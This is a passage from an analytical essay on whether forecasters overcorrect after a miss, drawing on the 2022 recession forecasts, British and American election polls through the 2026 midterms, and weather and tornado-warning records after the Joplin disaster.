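By late 2022 the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly to bring inflation down, and many economists expected a recession. The 38 panelists in the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022) forecast 0.7% growth in 2023 and gave a 47.2% chance that GDP would fall in the first quarter. Yardeni QuickTakes' *Most Widely Anticipated Recession Ever* (2022) used the 47.2% figure to argue that a recession was less likely than people thought. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Livingston Survey* (2022), 16 forecasters expected the economy to shrink at an annual rate of 1.0% in the second half of 2023.

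Forecasters in other surveys were as pessimistic. *Recession May Loom, Economists Say* (2022), a summary from the National Association of Manufacturers, gives an average recession probability of 63% for the next 12 months, up from 49% in July. CFO Dive (2022) reported that 51 business economists had cut their growth forecast for 2023 from 1.1% in October to 0.3%. There was no recession, and the economy grew by 2.5% in 2023, according to the government's first estimate.

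The absence of a recession doesn't show that probabilities of 47% or 63% were wrong, since a well-calibrated forecaster who gives a 63% chance of recession should see none 37% of the time. The growth forecasts did miss, but the Philadelphia Fed panel's error of 1.8 percentage points is close to normal. In Bordalo and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of the consensus error for growth over a year is 1.7 points.

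Business economists lowered their growth forecast just before growth turned out higher than even the old forecast, so their revision took them further from the truth. If this happened regularly, the consensus coefficient for growth would be negative, but over the long record it is positive (+0.44 in the Philadelphia Fed's survey). The recession forecast was therefore an exception, perhaps because nearly everyone was watching the same interest rates. Two-thirds of the business economists named excessive monetary tightening as the greatest downside risk.

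The published averages can't establish whether the recession forecast was an overcorrection by economists who had missed inflation and didn't want to be complacent again. Forecasters had a good independent reason for pessimism, and they were now forecasting growth, not the inflation they had missed. A proper test would check whether the panelists who underestimated inflation most in 2021 were also the most pessimistic about growth in 2022, given the same data. Researchers could run this test with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which identifies each anonymous panelist by a number.

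The pessimism faded slowly. In the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2023 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2023), panelists lowered the chance of a contraction during 2023 but still considered it significant. Late that year, after several quarters of growth, they put the chance of a contraction in the current quarter at 31.8%, only slightly below the 33.9% and 36.3% they had given in the third and fourth quarters of 2022. They also raised the probabilities for the next three quarters, according to the Philadelphia Fed. GDP grew in both of those 2022 quarters and in the late-2023 quarter. If the three current-quarter risks had been correct and independent, growth in all three quarters would have happened about 29% of the time, and more often if the same conditions drove the risk in each quarter.

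## Election polls after a miss

Pollsters learn on a fixed date how wrong they were, and a few years later they face nearly the same question again. Economists usually respond to a miss by revising a number, whereas pollsters change whom they interview, how much each answer counts, or how they predict which respondents will vote. The next election tests the new method, so a run of elections can show whether pollsters correct too much, too little or the wrong thing.

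### Britain, 2015 to 2019

Before the British general election of 2015, the final polls showed the Conservatives and Labour tied at 34%. The Conservatives won by 38% to 31%. An inquiry chaired by Patrick Sturgis, a professor of survey research, blamed unrepresentative samples, not mistakes about who would vote.

A sample can match the population in age, sex and region and still be unrepresentative, because people who don't vote also tend not to answer polls. Prosser and Mellon (2018), in *The Twilight of the Polls?*, illustrate the effect with an imaginary population of 100 people:

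| Group | Would vote Labour | Would vote Conservative | Would not vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 young people | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 50 old people | 10 | 30 | 10 |

The Conservatives win this election by 35 votes to 30, or 54% to 46%. Suppose a poll reaches every voter and no non-voters, giving it 25 young respondents and 40 old ones. The pollster corrects the shortage of young people by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others until the sample matches the population. With the young weighted up to half the sample, the poll shows Labour ahead by 52.5% to 47.5%. The weighting gives extra influence to young voters, who mostly back Labour, to make up for missing young people who would not have voted. Prosser and Mellon found in their own research that this was the main cause of the 2015 miss.

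The pollster can fix the problem in two ways. She can recruit people who care less about politics, so that her sample includes non-voters who tell her they won't vote. Or she can keep her old sample and multiply each group's weight by its expected turnout, which is 50% for the young and 80% for the old. In this example, either fix alone gives the correct 54% to 46%. If she does both, she counts the low turnout of the young twice, because the young non-voters have already excluded themselves. Her poll then shows the Conservatives ahead by about 60% to 40%, a lead of 19 points when the true lead is 8.

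Something similar seems to have happened in 2017. Pollsters improved their samples, and many also began adjusting for the expected turnout of different groups. Sturgis and the political scientist Will Jennings compared eleven polls before and after these adjustments. The average Conservative lead was 5 points before and 10 points after, whereas turnout weights had moved the lead by less than 1 point in 2015. The actual lead in 2017 was about 2.4 points, so the adjustments increased the average error in these polls from less than 3 points to almost 8. The final polls as a whole gave the Conservatives an average lead of about 8 points, which was between 5 and 6 points too high. In 2015, polls had underestimated the Conservative lead by 7 points.

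The inquiry had traced the 7-point miss in 2015 to the samples, and the pollsters' turnout weights had too little effect to have caused it. Turnout was still a tempting thing to fix, because the people missing from the samples were non-voters. Prosser and Mellon say it is unclear whether the 2017 turnout adjustments failed because pollsters guessed wrongly about who would vote or because of how they applied the adjustments. Kantar included expected turnout in the targets to which it weighted its sample, and its final poll had the Conservatives 5 points ahead. ICM, by contrast, weighted its sample to the whole population first and then adjusted each group for turnout. Its final poll had them 12 points ahead, and Prosser and Mellon report that the adjustment increased its error. Ipsos MORI's final poll had them 8 points ahead.

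In 2017, the polling company YouGov's statistical model estimated how each type of voter in each constituency would vote, and it correctly forecast that no party would win a majority. Every other forecast pointed to a Conservative majority, including YouGov's own final conventional poll, which had the Conservatives 7 points ahead. YouGov didn't fully trust the model and published the conventional poll as its final call. Its doubt was reasonable, since a similar YouGov model had forecast a comfortable win for Hillary Clinton in 2016. The day before the 2015 election, another company, Survation, found a 6-point Conservative lead, which was nearly right, but held the poll back because the result looked wrong. In 2017 it published its final poll, which showed a lead of only 1 point and was also nearly right.

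According to Prosser and Mellon, pollsters also made their polls less accurate by changing their methods during the campaign for the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The December 2019 election is a counterexample. Most of the companies that had adopted turnout models based on age and class dropped them or cut them back, and relied more on what respondents said about whether they would vote. The final polls had the Conservatives about 10 points ahead on average, and the party won by about 11.5.

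A large correction after a miss doesn't always overshoot. After 2017, pollsters could calculate what each poll would have shown without its turnout adjustment, and they removed a component that had clearly done harm. After 2015, they had added one without comparable evidence that it would help. Forecasters of AI progress who miss can often make a similar check by recalculating an old forecast with one assumption changed before deciding which assumption to blame. One accurate election is weak evidence, though, and some of the success in 2019 may have been luck.

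### American polls and Trump's voters

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, reviews the polls after each presidential election. AAPOR's *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* gives the average miss in the Democrats' margin over the Republicans, for polls of all offices in the last two weeks of each campaign:

| Election | Type | Average miss |
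|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Presidential | 3.1 points too favorable to Democrats |
| 2018 | Midterm | 0.1 points too favorable to Democrats |
| 2020 | Presidential | 4.6 points too favorable to Democrats |
| 2022 | Midterm | 0.6 points too favorable to Republicans |
| 2024 | Presidential | 2.7 points too favorable to Democrats |

The clearest cause of the 2016 polling miss was that many state polls had not weighted by education, which strongly predicted how people would vote. Many pollsters then added education to their weights, but the average miss was larger in 2020, so the polls evidently had another fault that this change did not fix.

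Many pollsters next turned to weighting by recalled vote. They ask respondents how they voted in the last presidential election, then weight the sample so that the answers match the official result. Since most people vote for the same party in consecutive elections, this can correct a sample that has too few Trump voters, even if the pollster doesn't know why they are missing. AAPOR's task force tested the method by reweighting the raw data from several dozen 2024 surveys. Unweighted, the surveys were 8.6 points too favorable to Democrats on average. Weighting by demographics reduced this to 5.5 points, and adding the 2020 vote reduced it to 3.4, so the correction was still too small.

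It also made the polls agree with one another. In the battleground states, the typical spread between polls of the same presidential race fell from 3.5 points in 2016 to 2.3 in 2024. Some observers suspected pollsters of copying each other. AAPOR tested this by checking whether each poll was closer to the polls published just before it than to those published just after, and found no sign of it. It attributes the agreement to more pollsters weighting on the same political variables. Polls with the same weights are likely to share the same error, so their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate, and averaging them doesn't remove the error.

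The method depends on respondents reporting their past vote correctly, and people tend to remember voting for the party they support now. Prosser and Mellon report that 16% of people in Britain who voted Liberal Democrat in 2015 said a year later that they had voted for another party. In October 2026, Raw Story's *Pollster flags Trump voter phenomenon that may be causing polls to underestimate* reported pollster G. Elliott Morris's warning that some people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024 were now denying it.

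A few people who misreport their past vote can make a large difference to a poll. Suppose that 50 people voted for Trump in 2024 and 50 for Kamala Harris. Five of the Trump voters now support the Democrats and one of the Harris voters now supports the Republicans, so the Democrats lead by 54 to 46. A pollster interviews all 100, but two of the five who have left Trump say that they voted for Harris. The pollster therefore counts 48 Trump voters and 52 Harris voters, concludes that she has too few Trump voters, and weights the two groups equally. This cuts the Democrats' lead in her poll from 8 points to about 4.

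The pollster can't tell from these answers whether Trump voters are missing from her sample or present and denying their vote. She should apply the weights only if they are missing. She can avoid the problem by asking people soon after the election how they voted and keeping the answers, as companies with permanent online panels generally do.

Pew Research Center's *Why and how we’re weighting surveys for past presidential vote* gives three reasons for adopting the method in June 2025. Pew's polls had again understated support for Trump in 2024, even though it was already weighting by party. States had finished updating their records of who had voted, so Pew could check which members of its panel had actually voted. New research on the method had also just appeared. The last two reasons bore directly on whether the new weights would work.

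### The 2026 midterms

In the last three weeks of the 2026 campaign, polls of the national vote for the House of Representatives had the Democrats about 9 points ahead, but they won by about 14 (Morris, 2026, *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*). Democrats also beat their polling averages by about 3 points in the typical Senate, House or governor's race. The polls missed by almost 10 points in the Georgia Senate race and by about 9 in the Texas and North Carolina Senate races. Morris puts the average miss at 3.5 points, compared with 2.8 in a typical election since 1998.

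Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, suggested that pollsters might have overcorrected. They had understated Trump's support in three presidential elections in a row, and their main worry going into 2026 was that Republicans were missing from their samples. Rothschild cites a Pew analysis which found that nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 weighted by party or past vote. If Republicans were no longer missing, or if many of Trump's 2024 voters didn't vote, the same weights would make the polls overstate Republican support.

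Morris blames pollsters' models of turnout instead. His evidence comes mainly from his own poll, which weights all adults so that their recalled votes match Trump's 1.5-point win in 2024. Among respondents who said they would definitely vote in 2026, Harris had beaten Trump by 5.2 points. The people who did vote in 2026 had backed Harris by about 5 points, according to a survey of voters called The Voter Poll. The two surveys also agreed closely on how each group voted:

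| How people voted in 2024 | Morris's poll before the election | The Voter Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | 9% Democratic, 89% Republican | 7% Democratic, 91% Republican |
| Harris | 97% Democratic, 2% Republican | 97% Democratic, 2% Republican |
| Did not vote | 70% Democratic, 22% Republican | 71% Democratic, 25% Republican |

In September and October, the "definitely" group favored the Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the result. Morris concludes that pollsters in general reached the right people but misjudged which of them would vote, and that the models that relied most on voting history did worst. *How the polls underestimated the Democrats* (Morris and Nir, 2026) also cites a surge of new and infrequent voters, whom such models tend to rate as unlikely to vote.

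The figures in the right-hand column allow a rough check, assuming that people who skipped the 2024 election made up a tenth of voters in 2026. If the other voters had backed Trump by 1.5 points, as the 2024 electorate did, the Democrats would have led by about 8 points. If they had backed Harris by 5 points, the Democrats would have led by about 14. A pollster who knew exactly how each group would vote, but assumed that Trump's and Harris's supporters would turn out in 2024's proportions, would therefore have underestimated the Democrats' lead by about 5 points, which is about the size of the national miss.

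The check also shows that the two explanations overlap. Weighting all adults to the 2024 result is sound if they remember their votes accurately, because the past votes of the adult population hardly change in two years. Weighting only the likely voters to that result, however, assumes that the electorate will have the same political makeup as last time. AAPOR had warned after 2024 that forcing a poll to match the past electorate makes it less sensitive to real change. A pollster who did this in 2026 because she had missed Trump's voters in 2024 was both overcorrecting and misjudging turnout.

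Pollsters made much the same assumption in 2024, but the error went the other way. According to AAPOR, most surveys that year assumed an electorate distributed much like that of 2020. Turnout rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in counties that had backed Joe Biden, so the polls were too Democratic. In 2026, Democrats were more enthusiastic than Republicans, and polls that expected the usual voters were too Republican. Expecting the last electorate to return is a form of anchoring, and it can produce misses in opposite directions without any overcorrection. I think this accounts for more of the 2026 miss than overcorrection does, although Morris's evidence has weaknesses.

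Morris has a stake in the question, since his own poll weights by past vote. In September he predicted that polls might understate the Democrats because of how pollsters were making their samples politically representative. He was right about the direction but has since changed his main explanation. The Voter Poll is also a survey and has its own errors. Morris acknowledges that his comparison of past votes would not reveal a shortage of Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats. The table suggests that his poll had no such shortage, since it found slightly more switchers than The Voter Poll did, but the table covers only one pollster.

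An observation from Pew gives some support to the overcorrection reading. Keeter (2026) notes in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to answer polls that year and were also more engaged in the election. A pollster who saw too many Harris voters among her likely voters would naturally weight them down. This would have been right in 2020, when the polls were far too Democratic, but in 2026 part of the surplus came from people who were eager both to answer polls and to vote, so removing it would have thrown away information about turnout.

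Pollsters who adjust their samples to match a measure of party identification can make a similar mistake. *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party* (2026), from Morris's newsletter Strength In Numbers, explains that his poll used a three-year average of Pew's figures as one of its targets. If the Democrats gain 6 points on the Republicans in party identification and keep the gain for a year, a three-year average will show only about 2 points of it.

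### Presidential years and midterms

Polls were too Democratic in all three presidential elections from 2016 to 2024 but were almost exactly right on average in the 2018 and 2022 midterms. AAPOR's explanation is that presidential elections draw in more marginal voters, who are hard to reach and whose turnout is hard to predict. This suggests that the Trump voters whom polls miss mostly vote only when he is on the ballot. If so, an adjustment meant to account for them would have little to correct in a midterm and would push the polls too far toward the Republicans.

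Overcorrection fits this pattern, and AAPOR's reweighting gives a rough idea of how much of the miss it could explain. Adding past vote to the weighting of the 2024 surveys moved them about 2 points toward the Republicans. If the same step moved the 2026 polls by 2 points, and none of that shift was needed, it would account for a little over half of the 3.5-point average miss and less than half of the 5-point miss in the national House vote. The rest would need another cause, and turnout is the obvious candidate.

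Anyone who attributes the 2026 miss to turnout has to explain why pollsters judged the electorate well enough in 2018 and 2022. AAPOR considered midterm electorates easier to predict than presidential ones. A few weeks before the election, Dimock (2026) argued the opposite in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, because midterms have low turnout and people are bad at predicting whether they will vote. The 2014 midterms give him some support, since faulty turnout models also contributed to that year's miss, according to Prosser and Mellon. But the 2014 polls understated the Republicans, so turnout models can apparently err in either direction, depending on which party's supporters are unusually keen to vote.

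AAPOR surveyed 39 polling firms and found that in 2024, those that modeled turnout from several characteristics, or used official voting records, were somewhat more accurate than those that relied on what respondents said. It cautioned that the differences were small and might reflect other features of the firms. In 2026, by contrast, Morris's respondents who said they would definitely vote were closer to the result than the average poll, and models that leaned on voting history were the furthest away. A pollster who overhauled her turnout model because of 2024 alone would have repeated the mistake British pollsters made in 2017.

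Sturgis and Jennings's method could settle much of the argument about 2026. Each firm would recalculate its final poll without the past-vote weights, then without the turnout model, and compare both figures with the election result. If the past-vote weights moved most polls away from the result, the case for overcorrection would be much stronger.

### Whether one miss predicts the next

The size of polling errors is fairly predictable. Prosser and Mellon report that Jennings and Wlezien assembled 26,971 polls from 338 elections in 45 countries over more than 70 years and found that the average error had stayed about the same or even fallen slightly. A miss of a few points should therefore not surprise anyone, nor does it show that polling has broken down. *The politics of polling* (2018), a report by a committee of the British House of Lords, examined the long-run record after three British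 votes in a row that embarrassed pollsters, and found no significant decline in accuracy.

The direction of the error is much harder to predict. AAPOR reports that American presidential polls have understated each party about equally often since the 1930s. In its figures for presidential elections from 2000 to 2024, both national and state polls missed in the same direction as in the previous election three times out of six, the rate expected by chance. Two of those three matches come from the run of 2016, 2020 and 2024, when Trump was on the ballot. If the directions were random, three misses in a row would all go the same way a quarter of the time, so the run is only weak evidence of a lasting lean. AAPOR leaves open whether the run will continue without him.

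Pollsters and the public also react to some errors much more than to others. Prosser and Mellon list nine British elections between 1945 and 2017 in which the polls were wrong about the gap between the two main parties by at least 5 points. People remember only 1970, 1992 and 2015 as polling failures, because the polls had the wrong winner in those years. The other six include 1997 and 2001, when Labour won easily, as expected. If pollsters overhaul their methods mainly after the misses that embarrass them, they learn from a small and unrepresentative part of their record.

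The same thing could happen after 2026, because the polls were right that the Democrats would win the House but wrong about some individual races. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) lists the Texas governor's race and the South Carolina Senate race, where the Republican led the final polling average but the Democrat won. These two races may attract more attention than Georgia's Senate race, where the polls missed by almost 10 points, though they give pollsters no more information about what went wrong.

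### Readers who make their own corrections

After a miss, pollsters adjust their methods, and readers often adjust the published numbers in their heads. Many Democratic voters did this before the 2026 election, according to Marc Novicoff of The Atlantic, quoted in Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026). They remembered that polls had understated Trump by about 3 points in both 2016 and 2024, and braced for disappointment. A reader who subtracted 3 points from the Democrats' 9-point lead would have expected them to win by 6. But the polls had understated the Democrats' margin by about 5 points, so her adjustment increased the error to about 8.

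The main problem with this kind of correction is that the pollsters had seen the same misses and had already adjusted for them. A reader who subtracts 3 points from a poll weighted by past vote is correcting twice, like the pollster in the British example who repairs her sample and then applies a turnout adjustment anyway. This mistake is hard to avoid because pollsters often don't publish enough detail for readers to know how much correction a poll already includes.

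Suppose a reader had subtracted the average miss of the previous presidential election from the polls in every election since 2018. For 2026, the table uses Morris's average of 3.5 points, which he calculated a little differently from AAPOR's figures:

| Election | Average miss of the polls | Miss after the reader's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 midterm | 0.1 too Democratic | 3.0 too Republican |
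| 2020 presidential | 4.6 too Democratic | 1.5 too Democratic |
| 2022 midterm | 0.6 too Republican | 5.2 too Republican |
| 2024 presidential | 2.7 too Democratic | 1.9 too Republican |
| 2026 midterm | 3.5 too Republican | 6.2 too Republican |

The correction reduces the miss in both presidential elections and increases it in all three midterms. Over the five elections, it raises the average miss from 2.3 points to 3.6. Applying it only in presidential years would have worked well, but only two elections support that rule, and nobody could have been confident of it in advance. Formal methods of correcting a group's forecasts for its past errors have the same problem.

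Readers could instead widen their range of possible results without moving its center, because polling errors have been predictable in size but not in direction. In 2026, a reader who took the 9-point lead at face value but allowed for a miss of 5 points either way would have had the actual result within their range. British broadcasters did something similar in 2017. Several told the House of Lords committee that they had deliberately given voting polls less prominence in their election coverage after the recent failures. Their caution did not depend on guessing which party the polls would overstate, so it was still useful when the error changed direction that year.

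Nate Cohn, the New York Times's polling analyst, expected in *Polling is becoming more of an art than a science* that worries about missing Republicans would last until the polls either get a high-turnout presidential election exactly right or "even underestimate the Democrats". If pollsters keep adding corrections until then, they may well stop only after they have gone too far. The 2026 polls did underestimate the Democrats, but that was a midterm, and polls had not been missing Republicans in midterms. A pollster who now removes her past-vote weights because of 2026 could find in 2028 that the voters those weights were meant to represent are voting again.

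## Weather forecasts and warnings after a failure

Weather forecasters mostly learn from misses on ordinary rain forecasts without overcorrecting. They are the experts we would most expect to manage this, because they learn the next day whether it rained and then make the same kind of forecast again, while pollsters wait two years or more to find out whether a new method works.

### What daily feedback buys

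Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Checking this takes many forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on 100 days, it will typically rain on 16 to 24 of them, a gap of up to 4 percentage points from the forecast. Over 10,000 such forecasts, the typical gap shrinks to 0.4 points. The US National Weather Service has attached probabilities to its rain forecasts nationwide since 1965, so it has had plenty of data for checking calibration.

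In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011), Bickel, Floehr and Kim matched 1.4 million of the Weather Service's rain probabilities with rainfall records from 734 stations over two years. The skill score in the table is the share of squared error that the forecasts eliminate relative to always forecasting the average frequency of rain.

| Season and lead time | Average forecast | How often it rained | Skill score |
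|---|---|---|---|
| October–March, 1 day ahead | 20.1% | 21.8% | 0.47 |
| October–March, 2 days | 18.8% | 21.9% | 0.41 |
| October–March, 3 days | 16.8% | 21.8% | 0.33 |
| April–September, 1 day | 18.9% | 22.0% | 0.36 |
| April–September, 2 days | 17.5% | 21.9% | 0.30 |
| April–September, 3 days | 15.8% | 21.9% | 0.22 |

The forecasts were somewhat too low on average. This may be partly because the Weather Service's website left chances of 0%, and usually 10%, blank, and Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0%.

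A forecaster who overreacts to the latest data gives probabilities that are too extreme, so rain becomes more frequent by less than the forecasts rise. The slope of rain frequency on the forecast shows this, and it follows from figures that Bickel and colleagues published:

slope = (variance of forecasts + variance of outcomes + average error² − mean squared error) / (2 × variance of forecasts)

For one-day forecasts in the colder months, this gives (0.093 + 0.170 + 0.0003 − 0.090) / 0.186, or 0.93. Across all six rows of the table, the result ranges from 0.93 to 1.06. When the Weather Service raised its forecast by 10 points, rain was 9 to 11 points more likely, so the size of the change was almost exactly right.

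Most of its probabilities still failed a strict statistical test of calibration, but with hundreds of thousands of forecasts, even a small bias is enough to fail. Bickel and colleagues found that the penalty for miscalibration was about a tenth of the credit for telling wet days from dry ones.

Fast feedback corrects forecasts only if somebody uses it. The same study covered The Weather Channel, whose staff adjusted forecasts up to six days ahead but left later ones to the computer. At six days the slope was about 1. At eight days it was about 0.4, and the forecasts scored worse than quoting the average every day would have. In effect, the computer's forecasts moved too much in response to weak evidence. In a calibration table from Bickel and colleagues, rain followed 48% of The Weather Channel's 40% forecasts for California and Nevada, but only 46% of its 60% forecasts.

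A reader with such a table can correct the forecasts herself. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) describes someone who wants to act when the chance of an event reaches 40%. One automated system's forecasts run so far below the true frequency that she should act when it gives a chance of about 23%. This correction is safe because the error stays much the same over many forecasts. The poll reader who subtracted 3 points from the Democrats' lead had no such record.

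### Forecasts that jump back and forth

Weather centers rerun their models at least about every 12 hours, so anyone following a storm a week away sees many revisions. A forecast that goes from snow to no snow and back looks like overreaction. To reduce these swings and measure uncertainty, centers run an ensemble, a set of simulations with slightly different starting conditions. The share that produce snow serves as the probability of snow.

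Ensemble forecasts can also jump from one run to the next. *Evaluation of the consistency of ECMWF ensemble forecasts* (Richardson, Cloke and Pappenberger, 2020) compared successive ensembles from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), using forecasts of two large-scale weather patterns over the Atlantic and Europe up to two weeks ahead. Large jumps were occasional, and the largest tended to come 7 to 9 days before the date being forecast. This is likely because the simulations cover almost every possible outcome two weeks ahead and nearly agree a day or two ahead, so forecasts have the most room to change in between.

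Some of the jumpiness is due to chance. If the true probability of snow is 30%, an ensemble of 50 simulations will typically be off by about 6.5 percentage points, and two successive ensembles will typically differ by about 9 points when nothing has changed. Under the excess-movement test, this would count as overreaction. A forecaster who averages the two latest ensembles cuts the typical sampling error to about 4.6 points. Her forecast moves less than the newest ensemble, which looks like anchoring but is a sensible response to noise when little has happened between the two.

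How often a series of forecasts reverses direction gives a rough idea of how much of its movement is noise. *Forecast Jumpiness* (Hewson, 2017), a set of ECMWF training slides, starts from the rule that three successive forecasts will flip-flop half the time and show a trend half the time. This holds if each revision is as likely to be up as down, whatever the last one was. If the three forecasts are instead independent attempts at the same unchanging quantity, the second will be the highest or the lowest two times in three. A long record with flip-flops close to half the time suggests that the forecasts respond to real news, and a record closer to two-thirds suggests noise. Like Nordhaus's test of successive revisions, this check can be done without knowing the outcome.

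*Evaluating the consistency of ensemble forecasts* describes a different kind of jump, in which the new ensemble contains a weather scenario that the previous one did not. Such a jump is worse than a large move within the old range because it suggests that the old range was too narrow. In that case, the earlier forecast was overconfident, and the revision may be right.

Eva Regnier, in *Probability Forecasts Made at Multiple Lead Times*, worked out properties that a series of probabilities for a single event should have, whatever method produced them, and used them to evaluate the National Hurricane Center. Her approach requires the event to stay the same, which is easy to overlook. In October 2012, as Hurricane Sandy approached, the Center published daily probabilities of winds above 34 knots in New York City during a 24-hour period beginning about two days later:

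| Forecast issued | Probability | 24 hours covered, from 8 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| October 25 | below 1% | October 27–28 |
| October 26 | 6% | October 28–29 |
| October 27 | 42% | October 29–30 |
| October 28 | below 1% | October 30–31 |

Each row gives the forecast for a different day, so the drop in probability does not show a scare that collapsed within a day. The storm reached New York during the period with the 42% forecast. Forecasts of an event "within the next ten years" also cover a different period each year, so a change from one year's forecast to the next is not strictly a revision.

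### Holding a snowfall forecast steady

Richardson and colleagues note that jumpy forecasts can make people lose confidence in the forecasting system. That gives forecasters a reason to hide their revisions, as the Weather Service did in March 2017. On the Monday before a storm known as Stella, it predicted 18 to 24 inches of snow in New York City, the Durango Herald reported. That afternoon, meteorologists in Boston, New York, Philadelphia and Washington discussed computer models that had dramatically cut the expected totals for the big cities, but they kept the old numbers.

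Forecasters had expected up to two feet of snow from the Philadelphia region to New York, but Philadelphia's airport measured 6 inches, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Blizzard of '17* (2017). "Out of extreme caution we decided to stick with higher amounts," Greg Carbin of the Weather Prediction Center told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Claims Journal (2017). He worried that a lower figure would make people think the storm was no longer a threat, when it still was.

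The meteorologists had taken in the news but deliberately anchored the published forecast to its earlier value. The published numbers would have looked the same if the meteorologists had been slow to learn, but they later explained their choice. The case therefore shows that deliberate anchoring happens, but not how often.

The Weather Service would have done less damage if it had kept the blizzard warning but lowered its snowfall forecast. Suppose the new models had left a 20% chance of 18 inches or more. A city that should close its schools at a 10% chance would still have closed them, while a business that should cancel deliveries only at 50% would have gone ahead. By publishing the high total, the Weather Service in effect made the cautious decision for both.

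Early forecasts are useful even if they later need revising. In *Does Getting Forecasts Earlier Matter*, Anand (2022) found that American winter weather advisories issued further ahead led to fewer vehicle crashes, even when they were less accurate than later ones. The finding supports telling people early about a possible storm, but it is not a reason to withhold later updates.

### Tornado warnings after Joplin

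A forecaster deciding whether to issue a tornado warning can miss a tornado or raise a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of tornadoes she warned about, and the false-alarm ratio is the share of her warnings that no tornado followed. She can nearly always improve one by letting the other get worse.

A tornado struck Joplin, Missouri, on May 22, 2011, and killed more than 150 people. Part of the complaint afterward was that people had heard too many warnings, although one might expect such a disaster to make forecasters warn more readily. Davies (2011) quotes a nurse at a Joplin hospital who said people there had become "tone deaf" to the sirens.

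Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, examined warnings from 1986 to 2016 and found an abrupt change in 2012:

| Year | Warned before the tornado formed | Warned while it was on the ground | Never warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 26% | 8% | 66% |
| 2011 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| 2012 | 62% | 12% | 26% |
| 2016 | 50% | 14% | 36% |

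The false-alarm ratio also fell, from about 75% in 2008–11. For tornadoes that the service warned about in advance, notice averaged 15.6 minutes in 2012–16, down from 18.8 minutes over the previous 26 years.

A drop in both hits and false alarms suggests that forecasters had begun to require stronger evidence before warning. Brooks and Correia use a model to distinguish this from a change in skill. In the model, each storm gives the forecaster some amount of evidence for a tornado, and she issues a warning if the evidence passes her threshold. The amount of evidence follows one bell curve for storms that produce tornadoes and another, centered lower, for storms that don't. The distance between the two centers, in standard deviations, measures skill. Moving the threshold changes the number of warnings but not this distance.

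Take 1,000 threatening storms, of which 100 produce tornadoes, the share that Brooks and Correia assume. A hit rate of 66%, the average for 2008–11, and a false-alarm ratio of 75% imply a distance of about 1.18. If the forecaster keeps that skill but raises her threshold until the hit rate falls to 51%, the average for 2013–16, the model gives these numbers:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
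| Old threshold: warning | 66 | 198 |
| Old threshold: no warning | 34 | 702 |
| New threshold: warning | 51 | 111 |
| New threshold: no warning | 49 | 789 |

The false-alarm ratio falls from 75% (198/264) to about 69% (111/162). The actual ratio for 2016–20 was about 70%, so a change of threshold with no gain in skill fits the record well. If skill had improved and the distance had grown to 1.5, the forecaster could have kept her 66 hits and cut her false alarms from 198 to about 125.

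Brooks and Correia checked other explanations. The mix of strong and weak tornadoes changed little, and that change accounts for less than a tenth of the drop in the hit rate. Warnings for severe thunderstorms, which had not come under the same pressure over false alarms, showed little or no change in 2012. The later years had fewer large outbreaks, which forecasters find easier. That should have raised the false-alarm ratio, but the ratio fell. The Weather Service's cut in the standard warning length from 45 to 30 minutes did contribute, because some tornadoes that would have formed late in a warning now formed after it had ended. Brooks and Correia studied the warnings and not the forecasters' reasons, so the link to Joplin rests on timing and on the calls for fewer false alarms that followed.

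Whether the new threshold was an overcorrection depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and Brooks and Correia knew of no estimates. In the example, the higher threshold avoids 87 false alarms and misses 15 more tornadoes, or about six false alarms avoided per extra missed tornado. It does more good than harm only if a missed tornado is less than about six times as harmful as a false alarm. That seems unlikely if a false alarm only means a few minutes in the basement. However, the hit rate fell most for the weakest tornadoes, many of which do little damage. False alarms would also do much more harm if they led people to ignore the next warning. Anyone deciding how serious an AI incident must be before it counts as a warning faces the same choice, but has no comparable record of hits and false alarms.

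### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

The best-known evidence that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings is Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). It compares tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from otherwise similar tornadoes were 12–29% higher and expected injuries were 14–32% higher. The data cover casualties but not how people responded to warnings, so the link to ignored warnings is an inference.

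Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed residents within a month of severe weather and compared what they said they had done with their county's actual false-alarm ratio. A ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action. Most areas had a ratio above 50%, yet 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and this perception did not predict what they did. It is hard to see how false alarms could discourage people who haven't noticed them, so some other difference between counties may explain the result. Trainor and colleagues also urge caution in interpreting it.

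In *Cry Wolf Effect*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed about 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States and found that neither the actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act, perhaps because those who follow warnings closely both notice the false alarms and take shelter. The null result for the actual ratio is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning over five years had been a false alarm, and many of those counties probably had only a few warnings, so the ratio may be too rough a measure to show a real effect.

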